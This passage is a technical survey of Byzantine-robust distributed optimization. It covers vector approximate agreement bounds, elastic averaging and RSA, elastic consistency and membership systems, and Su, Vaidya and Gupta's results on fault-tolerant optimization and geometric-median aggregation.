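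The safe area can be empty. Suppose three points form a triangle and one of them may be false. Leaving out each point in turn gives three pairs, whose hulls are the sides of the triangle, and no point lies on all three sides. Vaidya and Garg extend this to d dimensions with d + 1 processes, one of them possibly faulty. For i from 1 to d, process i holds a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and the last process holds the zero vector. When process i is left out, entry i of the output must be 0, so leaving out each of the first d processes in turn means the output must be the zero vector. But when the last process is left out, the entries of the output must add up to 1, so d + 1 processes are too few for one fault. A simulation argument like the one for the generals then shows that (d + 1)f processes are too few for f faults.

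One more process is enough, because of a theorem Helge Tverberg proved in 1966. Any (d + 1)f + 1 points in d dimensions can be divided into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point, called a Tverberg point. Removing any f points leaves at least one group intact, so the Tverberg point is still in the convex hull of the remaining points and therefore belongs to the safe area. For five numbers and two faults, the median is a Tverberg point, because the groups can be the smallest with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and the median alone.

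In the synchronous protocol of Vaidya and Garg, the processes first use a Byzantine broadcast protocol to agree on all n vectors, entry by entry. Each then picks the same point of the safe area by a fixed rule, so they agree exactly. The broadcast requires 3f + 1 processes, which gives the full condition

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1).

The dimension makes no difference for one or two parameters, and from three onward it sets the limit.

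In an asynchronous system, approximate agreement on vectors requires n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1. The additional f processes are needed because an honest process may have to finish without hearing from f others. The missing processes may be honest but slow, while f of those it did hear from are faulty. Vaidya and Garg describe d + 2 processes, one of which stays silent, and choose inputs for which each of the other d + 1 can safely output only its own input. Any two of these inputs differ by 4ε in at least one entry, so the outputs are not within ε of each other.

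These limits apply to protocols of any complexity. If each process only sends its current vector in every round and computes a new one from what it receives, the required number of processes rises to (d + 2)f + 1 in synchronous systems and (d + 4)f + 1 in asynchronous ones. Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, studied this simpler form in networks where not every process can message every other. There, each process computes its new vector by averaging its own vector with many Tverberg points.

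### A model with a million parameters

By the standards of machine learning, a model with a million parameters is small. With d equal to 1,000,000, the limits become:

| Faulty workers | Workers needed, synchronous | Workers needed, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,002 | 1,000,003 |
| 2 | 2,000,003 | 2,000,005 |
| 10 | 10,000,011 | 10,000,021 |

The system therefore tolerates about one faulty worker per million, compared with just under one in three when the workers agree on a single number. A hundred workers could protect at most 98 parameters against one faulty worker.

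Even a system that large could not realistically run the protocol. If each of a million workers sent a million numbers to all the others, they would exchange about 10<sup>18</sup> numbers for one update, not counting the repetitions that Byzantine broadcast requires. Vaidya and Garg find a point in the safe area by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. With one fault and 1,000,002 workers, their program has about 10<sup>12</sup> variables and twice as many constraints. Its size is polynomial in n and d for a fixed f, but it grows very quickly if f increases with n. There was also no known polynomial-time method for computing Tverberg points in arbitrary dimensions.

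The early asynchronous protocols also converged slowly. According to *Fast Multidimensional Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus* (2018), Mendes and Herlihy's algorithm works on one entry at a time, moving each process to a point in its safe area where that entry is midway through its range. In d dimensions, each round multiplies the disagreement by 2<sup>−1/d</sup> (Melnyk, *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, 2026), so halving the disagreement over a million parameters takes a million rounds. The 2018 paper reduced this factor to about 0.935 regardless of dimension, and Melnyk reduced it to about 0.707. Both keep the convex-hull condition, so neither reduces the number of workers needed.

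The limits on n come from a worst case in which honest vectors are unrelated. In the impossibility proof, each of the first d processes holds a vector at right angles to all the others. Honest workers that sample from the same data present an easier case, because their gradients are noisy estimates of one true gradient. The convex-hull condition does not use this shared target. Blanchard and colleagues considered these protocols to require too much computation in high dimensions, and based their own rule on the shared target instead.

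### Relaxing the convex-hull condition

Several researchers have tried to lower the required n by weakening validity. In *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, Xiang and Vaidya (2018) first required the output to be valid only when checked k of its d entries at a time. With k = 1, each entry is checked separately, and 3f + 1 processes are enough in any dimension. The output then lies in an axis-parallel box around the honest vectors, which is why trimming each entry could produce the harmful update above. Xiang and Vaidya proved that any k from 2 upward requires as many processes as the full condition.

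Xiang and Vaidya also tried allowing the output to lie within a fixed distance of the hull. This does not reduce the number of processes needed either, because the honest vectors may be so far apart that any fixed distance is negligible by comparison. They call these results "somewhat disappointing". They reduced the number only by letting the permitted distance grow with the distances between the honest vectors. For one fault and at least three dimensions, d + 1 processes are enough instead of d + 2 if the output may lie outside the hull by up to 1/(d − 1) of the largest distance between two honest vectors.

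*Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) instead assumes that processes can check whether an input is valid. With such a check, 3f + 1 processes suffice in any dimension, and the computation takes polynomial time. The approach suits inputs that come with some kind of proof. Gradients normally have no such proof, and the direct way to check a gradient is to recompute it.

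The most recent relaxation replaces the hull with a ball. In *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, Milentijević and Schmid (2026) take the smallest ball that contains all the honest vectors and require the output's distance from the center to be at most a fixed multiple of the radius. In synchronous systems, their protocol needs only n > 3f in any dimension, and the multiple is √6 (about 2.45). In asynchronous systems, it needs n > 4f, and the multiple is 2√10 (about 6.32).

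This removes the dimension from the limit on n, but the guarantee is loose when honest vectors are widely scattered. Suppose each of a million gradient entries has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. An honest gradient is then about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 away from the true one, and the ball has a radius of about 10. The output may be 24.5 away from the center, far enough to reverse a true gradient of length 5. The synchronous protocol also still requires a lot of computation, because it intersects balls around every group of at least n − f vectors. With 100 workers and 33 faults, there are more than 10<sup>26</sup> such groups. Averaging agreement, a condition that researchers developed for machine learning, instead measures the distance from the honest average.

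## Elastic training: tolerance of delay, loss and departure

Approximate agreement lets honest processes hold slightly different numbers. Some methods for training a model on many machines also allow such differences and are called elastic. "Elastic" has three meanings in this literature. In elastic averaging, each worker trains its own copy of the model, and a spring-like force keeps the copies close together. Elastic consistency limits how far a worker's view of the model may be from the current model. Elastic membership lets a training run continue while workers join and leave.

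Each of these helps a run cope with slow, lost or departing workers, but none protects a model against false values, and none led to the first rules for Byzantine gradient descent. Elastic training therefore played a smaller part in linking fault-tolerant computing to Byzantine-robust learning than one might expect. Still, elastic consistency brought crash and omission faults from distributed computing into the theory of training, and a small change to elastic averaging gives a method that tolerates Byzantine workers.

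### Elastic averaging

In the usual training loop with a server, every worker computes its gradient at the same parameters and sends it in every round. For a large model, this requires a lot of communication. Zhang, Choromanska and LeCun (2014), in *Deep learning with Elastic Averaging SGD*, let the workers communicate less often. Each worker i keeps its own copy of the parameters, x<sub>i</sub>, and trains it separately. The server keeps another copy, the center c. Together, the machines minimize

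Σ<sub>i</sub> [ loss(x<sub>i</sub>) + (ρ/2)·‖x<sub>i</sub> − c‖² ],

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The second term is a penalty that grows with the square of a worker's distance from the center, and ρ sets its strength. If ρ is 0, as Pramod (2018), in *Elastic Gossip*, explains, each worker learns only from its own data and the center never moves. Zhang and colleagues preferred a small ρ. The loss function of a deep network has many local minima, and workers that can move further from the center explore more of them.

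Gradient descent on this sum gives one update for the workers and one for the center:

x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = x<sub>i</sub>(t) − γ·g<sub>i</sub>(t) − α·(x<sub>i</sub>(t) − c(t))

c(t+1) = c(t) + α·Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub>(t) − c(t))

Here g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient that worker i computes at its own copy, γ is the step size and α = γρ. The penalty acts like a spring between each worker and the center, pulling each toward the other by α times the distance between them.

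Zhang and colleagues found that this symmetry makes the method stable. They analyzed a one-parameter problem, the loss x²/2, with the workers updating in turn. The method cannot diverge if γ and α satisfy a simple condition, which is the same for any number of workers. On the same problem, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an established alternative, could diverge exponentially.

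In the asynchronous version, each worker contacts the server only once every τ steps and doesn't wait for the others. Zhang and colleagues tested it by training image classifiers on graphics processors (GPUs). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they used four workers and values of τ from 1 to 64. DOWNPOUR, an earlier Google method in which workers send their updates to a server without waiting for each other, became highly unstable when τ was 16 or 64. A version of elastic averaging with momentum converged faster than the competing methods at every value of τ.

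On CIFAR-10, the momentum version with 16 workers reached 21% test error 11.1 times as fast as the best competitor, which used a single GPU. On the much larger ImageNet, eight workers reached 49% error 1.8 times as fast as DOWNPOUR. They contacted the server every ten steps, whereas DOWNPOUR did so at every step.

These experiments had no faulty workers, but the updates suggest how the method would respond to faults. If a worker stops, its term disappears from the center's update and the other workers continue. If a worker reports a false copy, it moves the center by α times the distance between that copy and the center, and nothing limits that distance.

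Suppose a model has one parameter, the center is at 1.0 and α is 0.1. Five honest workers hold copies at 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two faulty workers report 50. The honest workers together move the center by 0.01, while the faulty ones move it by 2 × 0.1 × 49 = 9.8, so it ends up at 10.81. In the next step, the elastic force pulls all the honest workers toward 10.81. In the asynchronous version, each worker calculates its own pull on the center and sends the result, so a faulty worker can send any shift, even if its copy isn't extreme.

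The center's update is a fixed weighted sum, so the proof that one Byzantine worker can control any such sum applies to it. Blanchard and colleagues cite elastic averaging twice in their 2017 preprint, once as a source on distributed gradient descent and once in a list of variants of averaging. They treat it as one of the existing methods that need replacing and do not build on it.

### A pull with a limit

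The weakness comes from the square in the penalty, because the slope of a square grows with distance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, used a penalty without this property. Their method, Byzantine-robust stochastic aggregation, also gives each worker its own copy and ties it to a copy on the server. But the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two copies' entries. An absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 at any distance from zero, so the updates become:

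x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = x<sub>i</sub>(t) − γ·[ g<sub>i</sub>(t) + λ·sign(x<sub>i</sub>(t) − c(t)) ]

c(t+1) = c(t) − γ·[ h(t) + λ·Σ<sub>i</sub> sign(c(t) − x<sub>i</sub>(t)) ]

The sign function replaces each positive entry with 1 and each negative entry with −1. For an entry of 0, it may return any value between −1 and 1. The vector h is the gradient of a regularization term, a mild penalty that discourages large parameters.

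Of the same seven copies, four are above the center and two are below it. If γλ is 0.1, the copy at 1.0 has no effect, and we ignore h, the center moves up by 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2, to 1.2. It would move by the same amount if the faulty workers had reported five billion instead of 50.

The center stops moving at 1.2, the median of the seven copies, with three copies on each side. It stops there because the median minimizes the total absolute distance to a set of numbers, whereas the mean minimizes the total squared distance. Changing the penalty therefore has much the same effect on the center as replacing the average with the median in an aggregation rule. The server doesn't need to know f, which many other robust rules require.

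Li and colleagues proved two results that favor opposite choices of λ. Both assume strongly convex loss functions, which curve upward everywhere at no less than some minimum rate. The first concerns the solution that is best for the honest workers as a group. An individual worker's gradient may be nonzero there, because its data may differ from the other workers' data, and a nonzero gradient pulls that worker's copy away from the solution. If λ is at least as large as the largest entry of any such gradient, the penalty holds all the copies at the common solution.

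The second result is a long-run bound on the squared distance from the solution, in which Byzantine workers contribute a term proportional to λ²f². A larger λ holds the honest workers' copies together more firmly but also gives each faulty worker more influence. This conflict worsens as the honest workers' data differ more. Li and colleagues recommend setting λ somewhat below the level that guarantees identical copies.

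The limit on the pull applies to each entry separately, so a faulty worker can shift all d entries by γλ at once. The total distance is then γλ√d, or 1,000 times γλ for a million parameters. Li and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the Euclidean length of the difference, which limits the total pull to γλ regardless of d. This version needed a larger λ, 1.4 instead of 0.1 in the test without attacks, and the two versions reached similar accuracy.

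The RSA experiments used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and 20 workers, of which four or eight were Byzantine. In one attack, the Byzantine workers sent vectors with 100 in every entry, and in another, they sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10,000. RSA performed about as well as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported gradients, and needed much less computation. Both did better than the entry-by-entry median and Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed.

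In a harder test, only two workers held the images of each digit. Every Byzantine worker sent a copy of one honest worker's message, so no check of an individual message could expose it. With four Byzantine workers, the data for two digits were missing, which limited the accuracy of any method to about 80%. Krum failed, and RSA did better than both medians. With eight Byzantine workers, the limit was about 60%, and only RSA came close to it.

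These results are encouraging, but they depended on tuning. Li and colleagues used a λ of 0.07 for most attacks, 0.01 for one in which eight workers reversed the signs of their messages, and 0.5 for the workers with different digits. An operator would have to choose λ without knowing which attack to expect. The classifier was also simple, and its loss meets the convexity assumption, unlike that of a deep network.

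A later method addresses another weakness of the sign function. Lin, Li and Ling (2021) point out in *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that the function gives tiny differences the same weight as huge ones. A Byzantine worker can therefore report a value just below the center in every round and exert full influence while looking almost identical to an honest worker.

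Their solution applies ADMM, the alternative to elastic averaging, to the penalty from RSA. Each worker keeps a running total of its differences from the center, multiplied by a constant, and clips each entry to the range from −λ to λ. It sends this total to the server instead of its copy of the model. A small difference now has only a small effect, and the server can reject any message with an entry outside that range.

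The server's update combines a worker's last two messages, so a worker that alternates between λ and −λ can swing its influence between 3λ and −3λ. Lin and colleagues argue that such swings are easy to notice and hard to turn into a steady push in one direction. Their error bound still has the λ²f² term. In the test with different digits and eight Byzantine workers, both methods worked, and the new one converged faster.

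RSA is the method in the Byzantine literature that is technically most similar to elastic averaging, but the papers don't show that it was derived from elastic averaging. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues. They cite a 2016 paper by Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz on robust consensus. The two methods are probably similar because both start from a standard optimization problem in which every machine has its own copy of the variables and all the copies must end up equal.

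### Elastic consistency

In distributed computing, consistency describes how closely different machines' views of shared data must match. Nadiradze, Markov and colleagues (2020), in *Elastic Consistency*, worked out how much mismatch gradient descent can tolerate. Let x(t) be the parameters after all the updates that workers have generated so far, and let v<sub>i</sub>(t) be the parameters as worker i sees them. A system is elastically consistent if there is a constant B such that, for every worker and every step,

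E‖x(t) − v<sub>i</sub>(t)‖² ≤ γ²B².

E is the average over the randomness in training. The permitted distance is proportional to the step size γ, so the views must get closer together as the steps shrink. Like approximate agreement, the condition keeps the machines' values close together, but it has no counterpart to the validity requirement.

B depends on what can go wrong in the system. Suppose each step adds up n gradients and multiplies the sum by γ/n, and the average squared length of a gradient is at most M². If a worker's view lacks f of the gradients, it is off by at most about γ·fM/n, so B is Mf/n. If the other n − 1 workers' gradients can each arrive up to τ steps late, the view may lack τ steps of their gradients, so B is (n − 1)τM/n. The last column below assumes 100 workers, 10 faults, a delay of 5 steps, a million parameters and M = 1.

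| Disturbance | B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| f crashes or lost messages | Mf/n | 0.1 |
| Messages up to τ steps late | (n − 1)τM/n | 4.95 |
| Updates up to τ steps late in shared memory | √d·τM | 5,000 |

According to these bounds, a delay of five steps disturbs a worker's view about 50 times as much as the loss of ten messages. Nadiradze and colleagues also describe how a worker can reduce the effect of lost messages by using its own gradient in place of each missing one. The error then depends on the difference between two honest gradients rather than on their length, which helps if all the workers sample from the same data.

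They proved that elastic consistency is enough for gradient descent to converge under standard assumptions about the loss. With a constant B, the error from inconsistency shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T steps. The error from random sampling shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so inconsistency matters less as the run gets longer.

They also proved that, for a certain quadratic loss and the worst possible views, reaching an error of ε takes a number of steps at least proportional to (B²/ε)·log(1/ε). Doubling B can therefore quadruple the number of steps.

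The theory also led to a practical method, in which a worker starts its next step before it has received all the gradients from the last one. In a test on two machines with one GPU each, training was about 20% faster with this method than with a leading scheduler, with no loss of accuracy.

The paper takes crash and omission faults from distributed computing without changing their meaning, and it cites a standard textbook for its message-passing models. It does not cover Byzantine faults, because its proofs require every gradient to be an unbiased estimate of the true gradient at the point where the worker computed it. A worker's view may contain errors, even errors chosen by an adversary, but the worker must process that view correctly.

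The definition can't be used to detect false gradients, because it compares a worker's view with the result of all updates, including false ones. In the original example of seven gradients, suppose every machine receives all seven reports, including both 50s. All the views then match, so the system is perfectly consistent, but the model follows an average of 15.01 instead of 1.02.

Nadiradze and colleagues also weaken the adversary by assuming it is oblivious, meaning that it decides which messages to delay or drop without knowing the workers' random samples. It could not, for example, delay only the gradients that point in a particular direction. Blanchard and colleagues instead let the Byzantine workers see the honest gradients before choosing their own.

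Elastic consistency appeared three years after Blanchard and colleagues' preprint, so it can't have led to that work. Dan Alistarh, who co-wrote the elastic consistency paper, had already worked on Byzantine training with quite different tools. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) assumes a convex loss and honest workers that sample from the same distribution. The server evaluates each worker using all the gradients it has sent so far. An honest worker's errors tend to cancel out over time, so the average of its gradients over k rounds should be within about 1/√k of the average true gradient. The server permanently removes a worker whose average is too far from where the honest averages should be.

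A second test multiplies each gradient by the distance that the model has moved since the start and averages the results. Alistarh and colleagues proved that Byzantine workers that pass both tests can do only negligible harm. The method works as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of rounds it needs to bring the loss within ε of its minimum is

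1/ε + 1/(ε²n) + (f/n)²/ε².

With 100 workers and ε = 0.01, this gives 200 rounds without faults, 300 with 10 Byzantine workers and 1,100 with 30. More workers reduce the second term, but the third depends only on the Byzantine fraction. Alistarh and colleagues showed that no algorithm can avoid this third term, apart from logarithmic factors.

The 2020 article on elastic consistency cites three other papers by Alistarh but not this one, and it cites neither Blanchard and colleagues nor the 1982 article on the generals. Research on delayed or missing gradients thus proceeded separately from research on false ones, even though Alistarh worked on both.

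### Elastic membership in managed clusters

Elastic membership began as a way to use expensive hardware efficiently. *Elastic Deep Learning in Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied two months of records from a Microsoft cluster with about 2,300 GPUs. Jobs sometimes had to queue, while at other times GPUs stood idle, and about 40% of the idle periods lasted less than four minutes. A training job could use these gaps only if it could add and release GPUs quickly. Saving the job and restarting it with a different number of workers, the usual method, typically took more than 30 seconds.

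The EDL system keeps a training job running while new workers load their software. One worker, acting as leader, then announces the step at which all workers will switch to the new arrangement. When EDL adds workers to a job that trains ResNet152, an image classifier, training pauses for 1.8 seconds instead of 70. EDL also keeps the total batch size constant and ensures that each pass through the data uses every example exactly once.

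Wu and colleagues treat a worker's failure as a special case of removing a worker. The leader expects a message from every worker in every step and considers a worker failed if its message doesn't arrive. The job can then either return to its last saved state or repeat the current step with the remaining workers. The second option is simpler but may leave some workers with a partly updated model. Wu and colleagues justify it by the known robustness of training to bounded errors, a property later formalized as elastic consistency.

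This design still uses the older theory to choose a leader. The workers do this through a coordination service such as ZooKeeper or etcd, which stores the leader's address and uses state machine replication to survive crashes. The replication protects that address but not the gradients.

In very large runs, failures became a more important reason for elasticity than idle hardware. *ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang et al., 2025) cites a training run of the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs that was interrupted about every three hours. Such a model is too large for one GPU, so each worker holds only part of it, and that part can be lost if the worker fails. ElasWave therefore stores a snapshot of the training state in the memory of other machines at every step.

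When a worker fails, ElasWave divides its work among the others. For example, if three workers each process two samples at a time and one fails, the other two process three each, so the total remains six. The system can also move layers of the model between machines, raise the clock speed of overloaded chips and reassign the streams of random numbers. On 96 Huawei AI chips, it processed data 1.6 times as fast as TorchFT, a widely used system that drops a whole copy of the model when part of it fails.

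One of ElasWave's aims is for a run to follow the same path after a failure as it would have without one. State machine replication relies on the same kind of determinism, but ElasWave has no second copy of the run to compare results against.

Kang and colleagues list workers that stop, workers that slow down, and changes ordered by the cluster's scheduler as the events their system must handle. They do not list workers that keep up but send wrong gradients. Software on each machine checks the hardware and may find a defective chip, but a chip that passes these checks remains in the run. Kang and colleagues also compare eight elastic systems by recovery time, speed after a change, and consistency of parameters and computations. None of these criteria covers whether a worker's gradient is correct.

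EDL has the same gap. It compares each worker's time per step with the median and removes any worker that takes more than 1.2 times the median for ten steps in a row. But it does not compare gradients this way, so the leader treats a worker that sends wrong values on time as healthy, and those values enter every update.

Adding a robust aggregation rule to such a system would require changing how workers exchange gradients, as well as replacing the average. EDL's workers form a ring, in which each worker receives a partial sum of the gradients from one neighbor, adds its own gradient and passes the result to the next. This reduces communication, but no machine ever has all the individual gradients, which are needed to compute a median or trimmed mean.

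New workers face a further risk because EDL chooses one existing worker to send them the current model. If that worker is faulty, even new workers that compute every gradient correctly may start from false parameters. An operator may accept this risk and rely on hardware checks in a cluster with one owner, but not in a training run open to strangers.

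## Byzantine optimization at Illinois, 2015–2020

In approximate agreement, any number within the range of the honest inputs is acceptable. Training instead requires the parameter value that best fits the honest participants' data. Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya, then both at the University of Illinois, took up this harder problem in 2015, two years after Vaidya's work with Garg on vectors.

In *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) consider n agents that have no server and can all message each other directly. Agent i has a private cost function h<sub>i</sub>(x) of one variable. In machine learning, x would be a model's only parameter and h<sub>i</sub> the model's error on agent i's data. The cost functions are convex, meaning their slope never decreases as x grows. All honest agents must output the same x, which ideally minimizes the average of their costs. N is the set of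 honest agents and |N| is their number.

### Why the exact optimum is out of reach

Suppose agent i's cost is (x − a<sub>i</sub>)². This cost is lowest at a<sub>i</sub>, and the sum of several such costs is lowest at the average of their a<sub>i</sub>. Four agents, at most one of them faulty, announce costs with minima at 0, 1, 2 and 5. The correct output is 2 if all four are honest, but 1 if the agent at 5 is faulty and invented its cost function. The messages are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can be right in both. Su and Vaidya proved that if even one agent may be faulty, no algorithm can guarantee finding the exact point that minimizes the honest agents' total cost for all convex costs.

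The faulty agent in this example follows the protocol without equivocating, exactly as an honest agent with a different cost function would. Byzantine broadcast gives no protection against it, because broadcast only ensures that everyone receives the same message.

Su and Vaidya therefore set a weaker goal. The output must minimize a weighted sum of the honest costs,

Σ<sub>i∈N</sub> α<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>(x),

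where the weights α<sub>i</sub> are nonnegative and add up to 1. This alone would let an algorithm put all the weight on one honest agent, so they also count how many agents have a substantial weight.

No algorithm can guarantee a nonzero weight to more than |N| − f honest agents. For example, suppose there are seven agents, at most two of them faulty, and five have costs minimized at 0 while the other two have costs minimized at 1. If the two agents at 1 are faulty, every honest cost is lowest at 0, so the output must be 0. The output must then also be 0 when all seven are honest, so the two agents at 1 have zero weight in that case.

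Su and Vaidya's algorithms reach this limit. They guarantee that at least |N| − f honest agents each have a weight of at least 1/(2(|N| − f)). With seven agents, two of them faulty, at least three of the five honest agents each have a weight of 1/6 or more, compared with 1/5 if all five were weighted equally.

### Trimmed gradients

In one version, the agents send each other complete descriptions of their cost functions, which is rarely practical. In a version based on gradient descent, they exchange only slopes, the one-variable form of gradients:

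1. Each agent finds the minimum of its own cost. The agents then use a Byzantine agreement protocol to choose a common starting point within the range of the honest minima.
2. In each round, every agent computes the slope of its cost at the current x and sends it by Byzantine broadcast, so all honest agents have the same n slopes.
3. The agents compare each new slope with the earlier ones from the same sender. If no convex function could have produced them, or if a slope exceeds a fixed limit, they remove the sender and restart with n and f each reduced by 1.
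4. They drop the f largest and f smallest slopes, add up the rest, and move x in the opposite direction by a step that shrinks over time.

In step 3, an agent that reports a slope of 3 at x = 1 and a slope of 2 at x = 2 is caught, because the slope of a convex function cannot decrease as x increases. Su and Vaidya proved that a faulty agent that passes this check in every round behaves like an honest agent with some false convex cost function. Checking against past slopes therefore rules out every lie except a false cost function, which is the lie that makes the exact optimum unattainable.

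The method converges because the trimmed sum of slopes never decreases as x grows, which makes it the slope of a convex function. The agents are in effect running ordinary gradient descent on that function.

Suppose five honest costs have their minima at the five honest numbers from the earlier example, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two faulty agents claim minima at 50. The honest agents end up at 1.2, where the slopes of the three middle costs cancel. The honest optimum is 1.02. This result gives the agents at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 a weight of 1/3 each and the other two honest agents no weight. The faulty agents could have produced the same result by claiming minima at 1.5 and 1.6.

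A faulty slope can also survive the trimming. As in approximate agreement, it then lies between honest values trimmed from the top and honest values trimmed from the bottom, so it equals a weighted average of the two groups. One group must have at least half the weight, which explains the 2 in 1/(2(|N| − f)).

The algorithm requires n > 3f, a limit that comes from the generals problem. Suppose each agent i votes 0 or 1 and uses its vote a<sub>i</sub> in the cost (x − a<sub>i</sub>)². The honest agents' common output then lies between the smallest and largest honest votes. If they round any fraction up to 1, they all end with the same vote, and if they all started with the same vote, they keep it. An algorithm for the optimization problem would thus also solve Byzantine agreement, which is impossible without signatures if n is at most 3f.

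Storing every past slope takes more and more memory. A similar algorithm that doesn't store past slopes guarantees a weight of at least 1/(2(n − f)) to only n − 2f agents, which in the example means at least 1/10 for each of three agents. The value of x approaches the set of acceptable outputs but may keep moving within it.

Byzantine broadcast in every round also requires a lot of communication. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization* (2018), a later part of the series that Su and Vaidya first released in 2015, eliminates the broadcast. Each agent keeps its own x and sends one message per round with its x and its slope. Every recipient trims the lists of x values and slopes, averages the remaining x values, and takes a step against the midpoint between the largest and smallest remaining slopes. This combines approximate agreement with gradient descent. The agents' x values become equal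 only in the limit, but the guarantee on the weights is as strong as before.

The same report covers crash faults, for which the loss is smaller. All honest agents have equal weight in this case, and a crashed agent has at most that weight, depending on when it crashed. The applications Su and Vaidya name include machine learning across data centers that cannot send each other their raw data.

All these algorithms sort slopes, which requires a single variable. Gupta and Vaidya note in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) that the methods do not extend easily to models with more parameters.

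### When the exact optimum is possible

By 2020 Vaidya was at Georgetown University, where he and Nirupam Gupta determined when agents can reach the exact honest optimum. Their condition, 2f-redundancy, applies to any number of parameters. For convex, differentiable costs, a point must minimize the sum of all honest costs if and only if it minimizes the sum of the costs of any n − 2f honest agents.

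For example, four sensors are locating an object in a plane whose true position is (3, 2). Each measures one combination of the coordinates u and v, and its cost is the square of the error in its equation:

| Sensor | Equation |
|---|---|
| A | u = 3 |
| B | v = 2 |
| C | u + v = 5 |
| D | u − v = 1 |

Each sensor's cost function is zero along a line, so one sensor cannot locate the object, but any two can because their lines cross only at (3, 2). With n = 4 and f = 1, n − 2f = 2, so the sensors have 2f-redundancy.

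Suppose C is faulty and reports u + v = 9. A trusted server looks for three sensors whose pairs all give the same position, and finds A, B and D. C cannot create a false match, because any group of three contains two honest sensors, whose lines cross only at the true position.

Without D, the condition fails because n − 2f is 1 and one sensor cannot determine the position. A and B place the object at (3, 2), A and C at (3, 6), and B and C at (7, 2). Any of these pairs could be the honest one, so the server cannot tell which position is correct.

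The general proof that the condition is sufficient follows the same steps. The server searches for a group of n − f agents and a point that minimizes the summed costs of every subset of n − 2f agents in the group. The honest agents form such a group, so the search succeeds. Any group the server finds contains at least n − 2f honest agents, and by redundancy, any point that minimizes their summed costs also minimizes the summed costs of all honest agents.

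To prove that 2f-redundancy is necessary, Gupta and Vaidya suppose that some n − 2f honest agents share a minimum that is not optimal for all the honest agents. The f faulty agents can claim costs that are lowest at the same point. These n − f agents then look like a complete honest group, and the remaining f honest agents look faulty. The server therefore needs enough information to find the correct minimum without 2f agents, because f are faulty and another f may look faulty. Gupta and Vaidya compare this to error-correcting codes, in which any two codewords must differ in at least 2f + 1 symbols to correct f errors.

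Their proof also shows that the condition is demanding, because an exact algorithm requires a point that minimizes every honest agent's cost individually. If all agents appear honest, the output must minimize the sum of all n costs. Any one of them might still be faulty, so the output must also minimize the sum without that agent's cost. Both sums have zero gradient at that output, so the omitted agent's cost must too. No single point minimizes all the costs with minima at 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4.

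With a trusted server, the proof requires only n > 2f, where n is the number of agents and f is the maximum number that are faulty. Gupta and Vaidya note that agents without a server can simulate one by Byzantine broadcast if n > 3f. The stricter limit thus comes from the need to agree on messages, which a trusted server removes.

The search through groups of agents is slow, since the number of groups grows very quickly with n and f. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2020) gives a faster algorithm that doesn't need a server. In each round, an agent ignores the f estimates farthest from its own, moves toward the others, and then goes to the nearest point that minimizes its own cost function. The proof also requires f/(n − f) to be below a threshold that depends on the shape of the cost functions and is never above about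 0.17, so fewer than 15% of the agents may be faulty.

Redundancy can be created deliberately, for instance by giving several workers the same data, an idea that later work on coded gradients develops. It can also arise naturally. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) states that 2f-redundancy holds trivially when all agents draw their data from the same distribution. This is true of the expected costs, but costs computed from finite samples have slightly different minima.

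*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) notes that noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve, so it relaxes the goal to an approximate optimum. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), a matching relaxed condition, (2f, ε)-redundancy, is necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to get close to the honest optimum. The remaining problem, calculating the error that sampling noise causes, is statistical.

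### Byzantine gradient descent

Su had already worked on that question with two tools from statistics, the geometric median and the averaging of batches. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume a trusted parameter server and n workers with s data samples each, all drawn independently from one distribution. They seek the parameters that minimize expected loss on that distribution, so every honest gradient estimates the same vector and a false cost function can no longer change the target.

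In each round, the server processes the n gradients it receives as follows:

1. It divides the workers into k fixed batches of equal size and averages the gradients within each batch.
2. It computes the geometric median of the k averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.
3. It uses this point as the gradient for an ordinary descent step.

With k = 1, the rule is the plain average, and with k = n, it is the geometric median of the individual gradients. Larger batches reduce the noise in each average, but one faulty worker can corrupt its batch's average. With 30 workers, four of them faulty, the server could use ten batches of three. At most four batches contain a faulty worker, so at least six are clean.

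The clean batches must be in the majority, so k must be more than 2f. Some clean batches may also be far off by chance, so Chen and colleagues set k to at least 2(1 + ε)f, where ε is any small positive constant. Since there cannot be more batches than workers, the method tolerates f faults if 2(1 + ε)f ≤ n, which allows just under half the workers to be faulty.

The proof relies on a property of the geometric median. If at least a fraction 1 − β of the points lie within a distance r of some center, and β is less than 1/2, the geometric median lies within

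2(1 − β)/(1 − 2β) × r

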